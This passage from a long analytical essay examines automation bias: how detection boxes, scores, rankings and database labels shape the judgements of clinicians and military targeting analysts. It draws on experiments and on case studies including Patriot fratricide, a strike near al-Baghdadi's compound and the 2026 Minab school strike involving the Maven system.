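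The Board also warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. From what is known, the classification had a strong influence because it settled the decision in practice. It is much less certain that the crews were biased. If they had no accessible evidence that the target was an aircraft, their error does not meet the condition that Jovchevski and colleagues set for either kind of automation bias.

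### Measuring a change of mind

Researchers usually measure influence by asking people for a decision, showing them the machine's output, and asking again. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the machine's answer. If an analyst disagrees with the software about 20 of 100 lorries and then switches to its answer on 10, her switch fraction is 50 percent. Some researchers divide by all the cases instead, which would give 10 percent for the same behaviour, so switch rates from different studies are comparable only if the denominators match.

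For numerical judgements, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

An analyst who starts at 40 percent, receives advice of 80 percent and ends at 60 percent has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight does not measure whether her decision changed. If she approves anything above 55 percent, the advice changed her decision from rejection to approval. If she requires 70 percent, she would have rejected the case with or without the advice.

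Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, point out that neither measure separates changes for the better from changes for the worse. Agreement with the machine is even less informative, because the person may already have held the same view. The researchers applied a larger set of measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the output of an AI system that was right in 70 to 80 percent of cases, and then gave a final diagnosis.

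| Study | Final answer matched the AI | Answer changed after advice | Changed to match the AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 8% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Spinal X-rays | 72% | 24% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 79% | 10% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 6% | 3% | 0.00 |

The influence index is agreement with the AI after the advice minus agreement before it, both corrected for chance agreement. In the MRI study, radiologists agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time after the advice but changed their answers to match it in only 3 percent of cases, so most of the agreement was already there. The highest index comes from the X-ray study, in which only seven orthopaedists looked at twelve images each. It deserves less confidence than the endoscopy result, which is based on some 12,000 paired assessments.

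Campagner and colleagues also compared two kinds of failure. Their automation-bias ratio compares the cases in which clinicians gave up a correct answer after wrong advice with those in which they kept it. It was 0.19 across all four studies, where 1 would mean the two outcomes were equally likely. A second ratio compares the cases in which clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with those in which they accepted the correction. It was 2.0 overall and 6.94 for the MRI scans. Wrong advice seldom misled these clinicians, but they rejected corrections more often than they accepted them.

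Those low figures should not be applied to a targeting cell. The clinicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, and people who have just given an answer have a reason to stand by it. In Maven, the yellow box appears with the picture, so the analyst has no earlier judgement to switch from. Her switch fraction therefore cannot be calculated, and the box's influence can only be measured by comparing her judgements with those of analysts who saw no box.

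### A change in the threshold

A machine can also influence operators by changing their decision threshold, the amount of evidence they require before saying yes. Signal detection theory separates this from their ability to tell targets from everything else. It uses two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of real launchers that the operator calls launchers, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of other vehicles that she calls launchers. Then:

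d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. A higher d' means the operator discriminates better. The criterion, c, describes her threshold. When c is zero, she favors neither answer, and when it is negative, she says yes more readily.

Suppose an operator has 80 percent hits and 20 percent false alarms without the software. Her d' is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and her c is 0. With the software she has 90 percent hits and 34 percent false alarms, so her d' is 1.28 + 0.41 = 1.69 and her c is −0.43. The software has made her much readier to say yes, but no better at telling launchers from other vehicles. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would miss this change, because in a test with equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, her accuracy is 80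 percent without the software and 78 percent with it.

On a real battlefield most lorries are not launchers, so the shift to a lower threshold produces more false alarms for each extra launcher found. Among 1,000 lorries of which 50 are launchers, an operator using the lower threshold finds five more launchers but raises 133 more false alarms. Benk and Miller test for this kind of shift in their experiment on decision thresholds, because switch fractions may not show it.

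A low threshold for firing is sometimes correct. Slides on the Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list the possible toll as thousands of deaths if a crew fails to fire at a missile and fewer than ten if it fires at a friendly aircraft. If the first error would kill 1,000 people and the second ten, a crew minimising expected deaths should fire at anything with more than about a 1 percent chance of being a missile. A commander who sets a low threshold for this reason knows he has done so. But when a red label lowers the threshold, no one has weighed the two errors, and the operator probably believes her standard hasn't changed.

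### How weak influences add up

An influence too small to notice in any one case can matter over many. If a screen's layout raises approvals from 30 to 32 percent, it produces about 200 extra approvals over 10,000 reviews. Nobody could identify those 200, and every operator could truthfully report that she had looked at the evidence. An experiment would probably miss the effect too. A researcher would need more than 8,000 reviews in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, far more than most laboratory studies collect.

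Weak influences can also accumulate within one decision. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the lorry is a launcher, which is odds of 0.25. Four cues then draw her attention to the lorry: a yellow box, a red score, a position near the top of the list and a highlighted line in the summary. If each cue multiplies her odds by 1.5, one alone would raise her estimate to 27 percent, while all four raise her odds to 0.25 × 1.5⁴ = 1.27, a probability of 56 percent.

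If the cues came from four independent sources, 56 percent would be the right answer. But on an integrated platform, the box, the score, the ranking and the summary may all derive from one detection by one model. In that case they are a single piece of evidence displayed four times, and only 27 percent is justified. An analyst who approves whatever is more likely than not would approve because of the repetition. Telling her how accurate the model is would not correct the mistake, because she needs to know that the four cues have the same origin.

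The four cues together would still pass the reversal test, because a photograph that divided her odds by ten would lower the probability from 56 to 11 percent, and she would refuse. Without a photograph, the cues together have decided the outcome, although each is a weak influence on its own.

### When the machine is usually right

One could object that strong influence is desirable if the system is accurate. Suppose a system is right about 95 percent of lorries and an operator about 80 percent, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree about 23 lorries in every 100, and the system will be right about 19 of those. An operator who always defers will be right far more often than one who never does, and she can do better still only if she can recognise the few disputes in which she is right. Among Skitka's students, those with the computer aid responded correctly to about 89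 of 100 events, against 84 for those without it, despite the errors the aid caused. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at a task they cannot check, and that human intervention may then be undesirable.

The calculation is valid only if the 95 percent figure applies to the case at hand. In 2003 Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. A crew could reasonably have trusted a system with that record. But the system was also operating amid about 41,000 coalition flights, roughly 4,000 for every enemy missile, and its success against missiles was little evidence of how well it could recognise a friendly aircraft such as a Tornado. The Board considered the automatic protocol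 suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

Jovchevski and colleagues also object on moral grounds. An officer who approves a strike should be able to justify it with reasons that concern that target, and "the system is generally reliable" is not such a reason. They argue that an error made by deferring to a machine is morally worse than the same error by a weapon to which someone had openly delegated the decision. To make operators think again, they propose design tools called reflection machines and defeaters. Their moral comparison is hard to accept in full, because a family killed when an officer overrode a correct machine has at least as strong a complaint as one killed when he followed a wrong one.

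Their argument is more persuasive about the purpose of the officer's approval. If he always defers to the system, he catches none of its remaining 5 percent of errors, and a headquarters that counts his approval as a safeguard is mistaken. A commander who has test results for this type of target in these conditions may reasonably order crews to follow the system, and others can then examine that order and hold him responsible for it. If crews follow the system out of habit while their commander believes they are checking it, nobody has decided that its output should be final.

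## How highlighting on a screen directs attention

When software draws a yellow box around a lorry, the analyst usually looks at the lorry before anything else in the frame. A box, label or colour that draws attention to part of a display is called a cue. Once she has checked the marked lorry, she tends to spend less time on the rest of the frame. After many frames in which the software marked everything present, she may also start to assume that a frame with no box is empty. The cues then influence her judgement of places they never marked. She is unlikely to notice this, because people remember poorly which parts of a picture they have searched.

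### Where the saved time comes from

A standard model of visual search assumes that a person inspects similar-looking objects one at a time and stops at the target. The average search then takes

search time = a + nT / 2

where n is the number of objects, T is the time needed to inspect one and reject it, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The model divides by two because people find the target, on average, halfway through. A correct cue leaves only one object to inspect, so the time falls to a + T.

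In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues tested cues that were always right. Volunteers wearing a headset that overlays images on the real world looked for one toy-block object among 32 placed around a room. An arrow pointing to the object cut the average search time from 10.2 seconds to 4.9. The team later set *a* at 4.6 seconds and *T* at 0.33 seconds. With those values, the formula gives 9.9 and 4.9 seconds, almost the same as the measured times.

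That room always contained exactly one target, but an analyst doesn't know how many launchers a frame contains, so she has to inspect everything to rule out others. That takes a + nT, or about 15 seconds in the same room, with or without an arrow. The arrow saves five seconds only if she stops after checking the object it points to.

### Stopping too soon

Psychologists call it early quitting when something conspicuous in a picture makes people stop searching sooner than they otherwise would. In an online experiment on the effect, 163 people looked for a T among rotated Ls on a noisy background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. One group saw no marks. For a second group, when an image contained a T, a red circle marked the T 75 percent of the time and an L the rest of the time. For a third group, the circle marked the T only 25 percent of the time.

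People who saw no circles found 63 percent of the Ts. Those with mostly correct circles found 89 percent of the Ts that the circle marked, but only 42 percent when the circle was around an L instead. People with mostly wrong circles found 62 percent of the Ts that the circles failed to mark, about the same as people without circles. The drop to 42 percent fits with how long people searched. When an image had no T and a circle marked an L, people with mostly correct circles gave up after 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 4.4 seconds for people without circles.

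The circles caused extra misses only when they were reliable enough to be worth following. Even then they helped overall, raising the share of Ts found from 63 to 78 percent. It was also partly sensible for participants to stop searching early, because when the circles were mostly correct, an image whose circle marked an L contained a T elsewhere only one time in five. When the circles were mostly wrong, this happened three times in seven, so a longer search was more likely to find a T. But participants faced no penalty for missing one. For an analyst looking for missile launchers, a one-in-five chance that one is still there would justify searching for several more seconds.

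People shown mostly correct circles also gave up sooner on images with no circle, after 3.5 seconds instead of 4.4. This did no harm in the experiment because images without a circle never contained a T. But real detection software misses some targets, so an unmarked frame may still contain one.

### When the software marks nothing

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first interpreted 60 mammograms unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with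 the AI.

Their eyes also settled on the images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' interpretation that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led to the undetected cancers. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, says that individual fixations also became shorter in these cases, but the researchers' abstract reports the shorter fixations, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, when the system raised a false alarm.

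The change in eye movements seems too small to explain a fall as large as 32 points. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without AI marks, and over that time the drop in fixation frequency amounts to less than one fixation. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the system had not marked it.

The false alarms also point in that direction. Among 14 cases without cancer that the system had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39 percent with the AI and 21 percent without it. In both sets of cases, readers became less willing to call a woman back for further tests. A higher decision threshold would have that effect even if people looked in the same places. Everyone did the unaided round first, so other changes between the rounds could also have contributed. However, the researchers found that correct AI output left fixation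 behaviour unchanged, so the readers had not simply become less thorough with every image.

A narrower search can also be more accurate. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI support, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5 percent of the breast area, down from 11.1 percent, and they spent 5.4 seconds on the region containing the cancer, up from 4.4. Their accuracy, measured as the chance that a reader rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case, rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

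The two results are compatible because their case mixes were so different. The AI system missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the British test because the researchers had chosen the cases to study its errors. Gommers, quoted by DOTmed, said that low AI scores appeared to reassure readers, who then moved faster through normal cases. That reassurance saves time when the score is right, but it can lead readers to miss a cancer when the score is wrong. Its value depends on how often the software misses cancers, which a reader can't tell from an unmarked image.

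### A more dangerous target without a mark

Software may mark routine targets well but have no category for the most important one. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, simulated this for the US Army Research Laboratory. Sixteen people, including eight Army personnel, searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly country displayed on the walls of a room. An arrow pointed to every tank and half the mines. On one trial in ten, the landscape also contained a nuclear device, which never had an arrow. The experimenters told participants that reporting the device was their top priority, and drew it with more contrast than the other targets to make it stand out.

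The arrows helped people find the tanks and mines but made them more likely to miss the device. The researchers called this cognitive tunnelling. The effect was weaker when the symbols stayed attached to the landscape as the person's head turned than when they stayed at a fixed place on the display. The design may have exaggerated the problem, because each trial allowed only one detection. A person who was quickly led to a tank by the arrow had less chance to find the device, whereas an analyst who confirms a tank can keep looking.

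Later evidence for tunnelling is weaker. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) tested for it on a desktop screen, in a headset and in virtual reality. In all three experiments, people missed an unmarked high-priority target slightly more often when a routine target had a cue. The difference was not statistically significant even when the results of about 120 people were combined (p = 0.14), and the confidence interval ran from about one percentage point fewer errors to ten points more. The high-priority target appeared too rarely for a precise estimate. The data are consistent with a small effect or none, and make a very large one unlikely, at least for the students and cues tested.

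People also overlook conspicuous things without any software. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and 83 percent of them failed to notice an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Two analysts working without cues may overlook different things, but if both rely on boxes from the same model, they are more likely to neglect the same part of the frame, so a second opinion is less likely to catch a miss.

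### A mark in the wrong place

A cue can also lead someone to the wrong object. In a second headset experiment from the same laboratory, Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, asked 56 psychology students to study a picture of a block object for five seconds and then find it among 48 objects in a room. An arrow, a small map or a picture of the object that stayed in view helped them. For half the students, the cue was wrong on 17 percent of trials. On those trials the object was missing and the cue indicated a near-copy that differed in features such as colour and shape, so the correct response was to report that the object was absent.

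Students using the arrow were right on 89 percent of the trials where it was correct and 13 percent of those where it was wrong. The map gave nearly the same result. With the picture, accuracy fell less, from 80 to 43 percent. The instructions had warned these students that the cues might "NOT BE PERFECTLY RELIABLE".

Each student saw only two wrong arrows, so the 13 percent comes from 56 trials. Many errors must also have been failures of memory, because a student following an arrow had to compare the near-copy with a picture last seen several seconds earlier. Even students with no cue chose the wrong object about a third of the time. The picture cue kept the correct object in view, and people who used it took longer and checked more carefully. An analyst who sees the word "launcher" beside a box, with no reference image of a launcher, is more like the students with the arrow.

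Experience offers some protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI falsely marked aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these cases as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, and experience did not protect the mammogram readers with a median of 14 years in the job. Experts may be better at dismissing a false mark than at noticing a missing one, because a false mark shows them where to check.

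### From mammograms to radar images

Radiologists and imagery analysts both search large numbers of pictures for faint, rare objects, and both may see the software's marks before they form their own view. The tendency to stop searching early should carry over to imagery analysts, because it also appears in an abstract task with letters and doesn't depend on medical knowledge.

The value of an unmarked frame carries over less well from mammography to military imagery. Screening mammograms show the same organ from standard angles, whereas an analyst may see desert, forest and city through several sensors in one shift. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024) reports that target-recognition algorithms perform poorly in complex, changing surroundings that training data can't fully represent. Unlike a tumour, an enemy can also deliberately exploit the algorithms' weaknesses.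 A crew that learns which camouflage defeats the software can use it on every launcher. An analyst's habit of trusting unmarked frames would then be most dangerous where the enemy had used that camouflage.

In screening, a mistaken "yes" normally leads to more tests before any treatment. A mistaken target identification also has to pass further checks, but the people doing them may start from the same highlighted box.

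An American experiment comes much closer to imagery analysis. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, See, Davis and Kuperman (1997) showed airborne radar images to 12 people who had never used radar operationally. Each image contained a Scud missile launcher, a similar-looking lorry and a communications van. The participants tried to locate the launcher in 180 images without cues, and in the same 180 images with four boxes drawn from an algorithm's output. They were right 79 percent of the time in both conditions, and their d', the measure of how well people distinguish targets from everything else, was also the same. Only their confidence rose with the boxes, from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale.

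Observers' accuracy depended on where the boxes were, which the average doesn't show. Observers were right 79 percent of the time without boxes, 88 percent when the boxes covered all three vehicles, and 71 percent when all four boxes were on empty ground. See and colleagues concluded that entirely wrong cueing is worse than none.

That conclusion needs some caution, because the 71 percent comes from the 60 images on which the boxes missed every vehicle, while the 79 percent covers all 180. Images that an algorithm gets wrong may be harder for people too. The results by terrain also suggest the sets of images differed in difficulty. On open ground, observers found the launcher every time when all the boxes were wrong, but only 86 percent of the time when the boxes covered all three vehicles. A fair test would compare the same 60 images with and without the misplaced boxes.

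False marks can also cancel the benefit of correct ones. See and colleagues cite an earlier radar study by Jauer and others in which unaided people designated targets correctly with a probability of 0.67. The probability was the same with software that added three false alarms to each image, but rose to 0.90 with one false alarm and 0.93 with none. An operator may therefore gain nothing from a detector that marks every launcher if it also marks too many haystacks.

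### Cadets who disregarded the labels

An Australian experiment found no such influence. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed each of 81 trainee officers 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance party with a remote weapon 500 metres away, and could fire by clicking a mouse. The orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one series of clips a stranger carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels. The rest had correct or incorrect labels imitating those of Athena AI, a commercial product that draws boxes around objects and names them.

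Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly. The object in the stranger's hands did, as did the stranger's clothing or sex in some clips. Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume people will give weight to the software's output, which these cadets apparently did not do.

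One possible reason is that the researchers had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong. But the warning can't fully explain it, because the students with headsets were also warned and still erred on 87 percent of trials with a wrong arrow. People's experience with the software may matter more than warnings about it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. The cadets had not seen a comparable run of correct labels that might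 have led them to trust the software.

Another explanation, that the task was too simple for labels to matter, fits only one of the two series of clips. Dobos and colleagues describe the right decision in their clips as obvious. In the sharper clips with a gun or a phone, the published estimates imply that cadets decided correctly about 95 percent of the time, which left correct labels little room to help. In the sharper clips of the other series, a similar calculation gives about 93 percent correct decisions when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29 percent when he held a camera, so most cadets seem to have shot the man with the camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of these errors but made no detectable difference, so disregarding the software was harmful in those clips.

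The sample was large enough to make it very unlikely that the effect was as big as the one Dratsch and colleagues found, but the experiment could easily have missed a shift of a few points. The cadets made about 970 decisions, spread over two series and two levels of image quality. In the sharper camera-and-rifle clips, they were right an average of about 61 percent of the time. Given the published margin of error, a correct label could have raised that to about 67 percent or lowered it to about 56 percent without producing a significant result.

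The most convincing explanation is that the cadets had nothing to search for. One stranger walked into view, and they would have looked at him with or without a box. Their labels could only add a word to something they were already watching. The students with headsets, however, needed the arrow to find one of 48 objects quickly. An analyst watching one suspect vehicle is in much the same position as the cadets, but one scanning a city for any vehicle of interest depends on the boxes to decide where to look.

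### The vehicle near al-Baghdadi's compound

In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. An American attack also hit a vehicle about 300 metres from the compound, killing two of the three men inside. The survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. He told NPR that his friends had been driving him home from work at an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that most American surveillance was trained on the compound, and that Maven's AI detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

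The description of the men and their injuries comes from Barakat and NPR's reporting. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. The most important claim here, that Maven played a part in the strike, rests only on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi relies on. The book was the first to report this, in 2026, seven years after the strike.

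If the account is right, the software worked as intended. The people watching were concentrating on the compound, and the software detected a vehicle that they had not been paying attention to. A test of its accuracy would count this as a success. A vehicle detector cannot determine whether the men inside are a threat, but a mark that appears close to a raid in progress may look like a warning, even if the software has only recognised the shape of a van.

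Without the flag, nobody might have seen the vehicle in time. In that case there would have been no attack, and by the size test the flag's effect was as large as it could be. But influence is strong only if contrary evidence could not in practice have changed the decision. If the commander watched the vehicle, considered its course and speed, and judged it hostile, his own evidence could have led him to hold fire. The flag's influence was then weak, even though two men would probably have lived without it. If he had only a mark on a screen near the compound and no time or means to check what it was, the flag determined his decision and its influence was strong.

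Shabibi's account of the strike does not establish what the commander saw, how long he had, or whether he knew that software had found the vehicle. The surveillance video and radio traffic from that night could probably show all three.

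## How ranking, filtering and summaries decide what the operator sees

Omission can be the strongest hidden influence on an operator, although she feels no push from it. When software marks a vehicle with a red score or a box, she can discount the score or open a second photograph. But nobody may ever look at a vehicle that is ranked 600th on a list or left out of a summary. The operator cannot weigh a report that never reaches her screen, and she usually has no sign that it exists.

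### The first 50 of 1,000

Suppose software finds 1,000 vehicles in a day's imagery and ranks them by how likely each is to be a missile launcher. Forty of them are launchers. An analyst has time to examine 50 vehicles, so she takes the top 50. The ranking is good, and 30 of the 40 launchers are among them. Suppose also that she recognises every launcher she examines.

With the software, she finds 30 launchers in 50 vehicles, fifteen times the average of two she would have found in 50 vehicles picked at random. But ten launchers remain among the 950 vehicles she did not open, and she cannot tell this from her results. She would have found the same 30 if the other vehicles had contained no launchers or a hundred. She can calculate her precision, the share of the vehicles she examined that were launchers (60 percent), but not her recall, the share of all the launchers that she found (75 percent),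 which she would need in order to know how many she missed.

Her own skill cannot raise that figure:

chance of finding a launcher = chance that it ranks in the first 50 × chance that she recognises it

The first term is 0.75, so the product cannot exceed 0.75 however good she is. Opening a random 100 of the remaining 950 vehicles would triple her workload, and she would still have about a one in three chance of finding no launcher among them.

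The omissions are also unlikely to be random. Suppose eight of the ten missing launchers are a new type that crews keep under netting, and the model scores them low because its training data contained few examples. The analyst correctly identifies every vehicle she sees and reports 30 launchers of the old type, and her headquarters wrongly concludes that the enemy has not deployed the new one.

A cut-off also gives tiny differences large effects. If a person looks at only the top 50 vehicles, vehicle 50 might score 0.714 and be seen, while vehicle 51 scores 0.713 and is not. No engineer would defend that gap as meaningful. A small change to the scoring rule makes little difference to most of the list, but it determines which vehicles near the cut-off a person looks at.

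The order of search results can influence people even when they are able to read all of them. In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson report experiments in which 4,556 people in the United States and India used a mock search engine to read about election candidates. All participants had access to the same web pages, but in different orders. An order that favoured one candidate could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more, and when the researchers disguised the bias, people could show no awareness of it. The figure may not carry over to analysts. Unlike the voters, they have a professional duty to search, which may weaken the effect, but they may also have a thousand items to get through, which may strengthen it.

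### When there is nothing to check

Automation bias can occur only when the operator could have checked the evidence. The radiologists who overlooked unmarked cancers had the whole mammogram in front of them. The analyst with the ranked list can open any one of the 950 remaining vehicles in a second or two, but she doesn't have time to open them all, so missing a launcher among them isn't automation bias. Whoever set the limit at 50, or decided how many analysts to employ, determined that some launchers would go unseen, perhaps without realising it.

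Warnings against trusting the machine too much do not help her either. An analyst who doubts everything on her screen still misses the ten launchers. If her doubts slow her to only 40 vehicles, she will probably miss more.

With a ranked list, somebody could look up how much of it went unread. Other omissions are harder to trace. A database entry may be correct when an analyst makes it but wrong ten years later, and the correction may sit in another system that does not feed the first. A language model may summarise a report and leave out the sentence that cast doubt on the report's main claim. The US strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab involved both an old database entry and a correction that had no effect.

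### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during lessons. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils there at 170 to 264, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

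Counts of the dead in the Iran school strike differ, and AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that there is no final count. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and Just Security reported at least 165. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren, while the UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children. CNN's *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) also gives 156 and says that 26 of the dead were teachers.

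The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, according to NPR's review of old satellite images (Michigan Public, 2026). A Washington Post analysis dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Workers also took down watchtowers, marked out a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

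The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies American commands with target data, still listed the building as part of the base. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports, citing people familiar with a preliminary military inquiry, that US Central Command relied on coordinates from this outdated data.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, and nobody updated its entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule.

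The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, the age of the imagery does not fully explain the strike. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that describes a 2018 commercial satellite image showing painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An image from about 2019 should have shown much the same things, unless its quality was poor. Perhaps nobody looked at it again, or whoever did already believed that the building was a barracks.

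### The checks that should have caught it

Under American doctrine, according to Just Security, target data should be current, and targeting officers should review intelligence from all sources before they accept a classification inherited from the database. An optional procedure called target vetting also tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is still unclear whether Central Command carried it out for this site.

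Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a further check. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers would normally look over each target again. If something seemed odd, they could ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. That comparison could have revealed the change, but someone had to notice something odd first, and a reviewer with only outdated information had little reason to suspect a problem.

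Bloomberg's sources said that nobody from any team responsible for preventing civilian harm reviewed Minab before the launch, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The pace of the opening assault also left less time for confirmation.

The planners could not have read the 2019 note because it was left out of what reached the people who built the strike package, so automation bias doesn't describe their failure to consider it. They could have found the school's website and its entry on Google Maps with a few minutes of searching. If a planner had those minutes but skipped the search because the software had flagged no problem, that would be a clear case of automation bias.

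A third body of evidence may have been on the screen. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that their target intelligence was out of date. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in the story, but O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) also lists ignored warnings among the causes that American media have reported. If the warnings existed and covered this building, the commanders knew that its label might be wrong, even though they did not know it was a school.

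### What investigators have found

In the most recent official findings, published in September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the base next door. It called the failure to update and verify the intelligence worse than negligence, because the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

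AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters story, includes a detail missing from most other accounts. According to the UN report, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, the decision rested on a recent claim as well as an old label, and a better-kept database alone might not have prevented it.

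The White House and the State Department rejected the UN report. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by 26 November, O'Connor reports, although officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. The public knows about its contents only from unnamed officials, some of whom may have wanted to shift blame from one office to another.

### How much the software contributed

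In March, former officials told Albergotti that people, not AI, were to blame. They said Central Command had compiled its list of fixed targets over decades, while AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving ones. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a search of Iranian business listings was enough to find the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism.

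Bloomberg's September account gives the software a larger role. Officials involved in the Pentagon review said that staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, and that the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it was unclear why. Palantir, which makes the system, responded that it was not responsible for the data entered or for detecting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed.

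These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Nobody has reported that a model misread an image or invented a fact about the school. People created the label and failed to correct it, and the software then carried it into a list of recommendations. Albergotti's conclusion that the early suspicion of AI "turned out to be wrong" was six months premature, because it addressed only whether AI had made the error, not whether people had relied on AI to catch it.

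The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, on how Maven combined its many sources into a "common operating picture". An officer working from such a picture could reasonably assume that it would show any conflict between two sources, which may be why users expected this. The assumption was false, so officers misunderstood what the absence of a warning meant, and in that sense the influence on them was hidden.

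Maven's effect on the outcome is harder to estimate because nobody knows how likely the strike would have been without it. The building had been in the database as a military site for years, and staff working by hand from the same entry might also have nominated it. In that case, Maven could have had little effect on whether the site made the list, but a larger effect on how early it was struck and how little time people spent on it. The system's logs could show what an officer saw when they opened the Minab entry, including whether it gave a date for the label or the imagery, and how long the entry stayed open.

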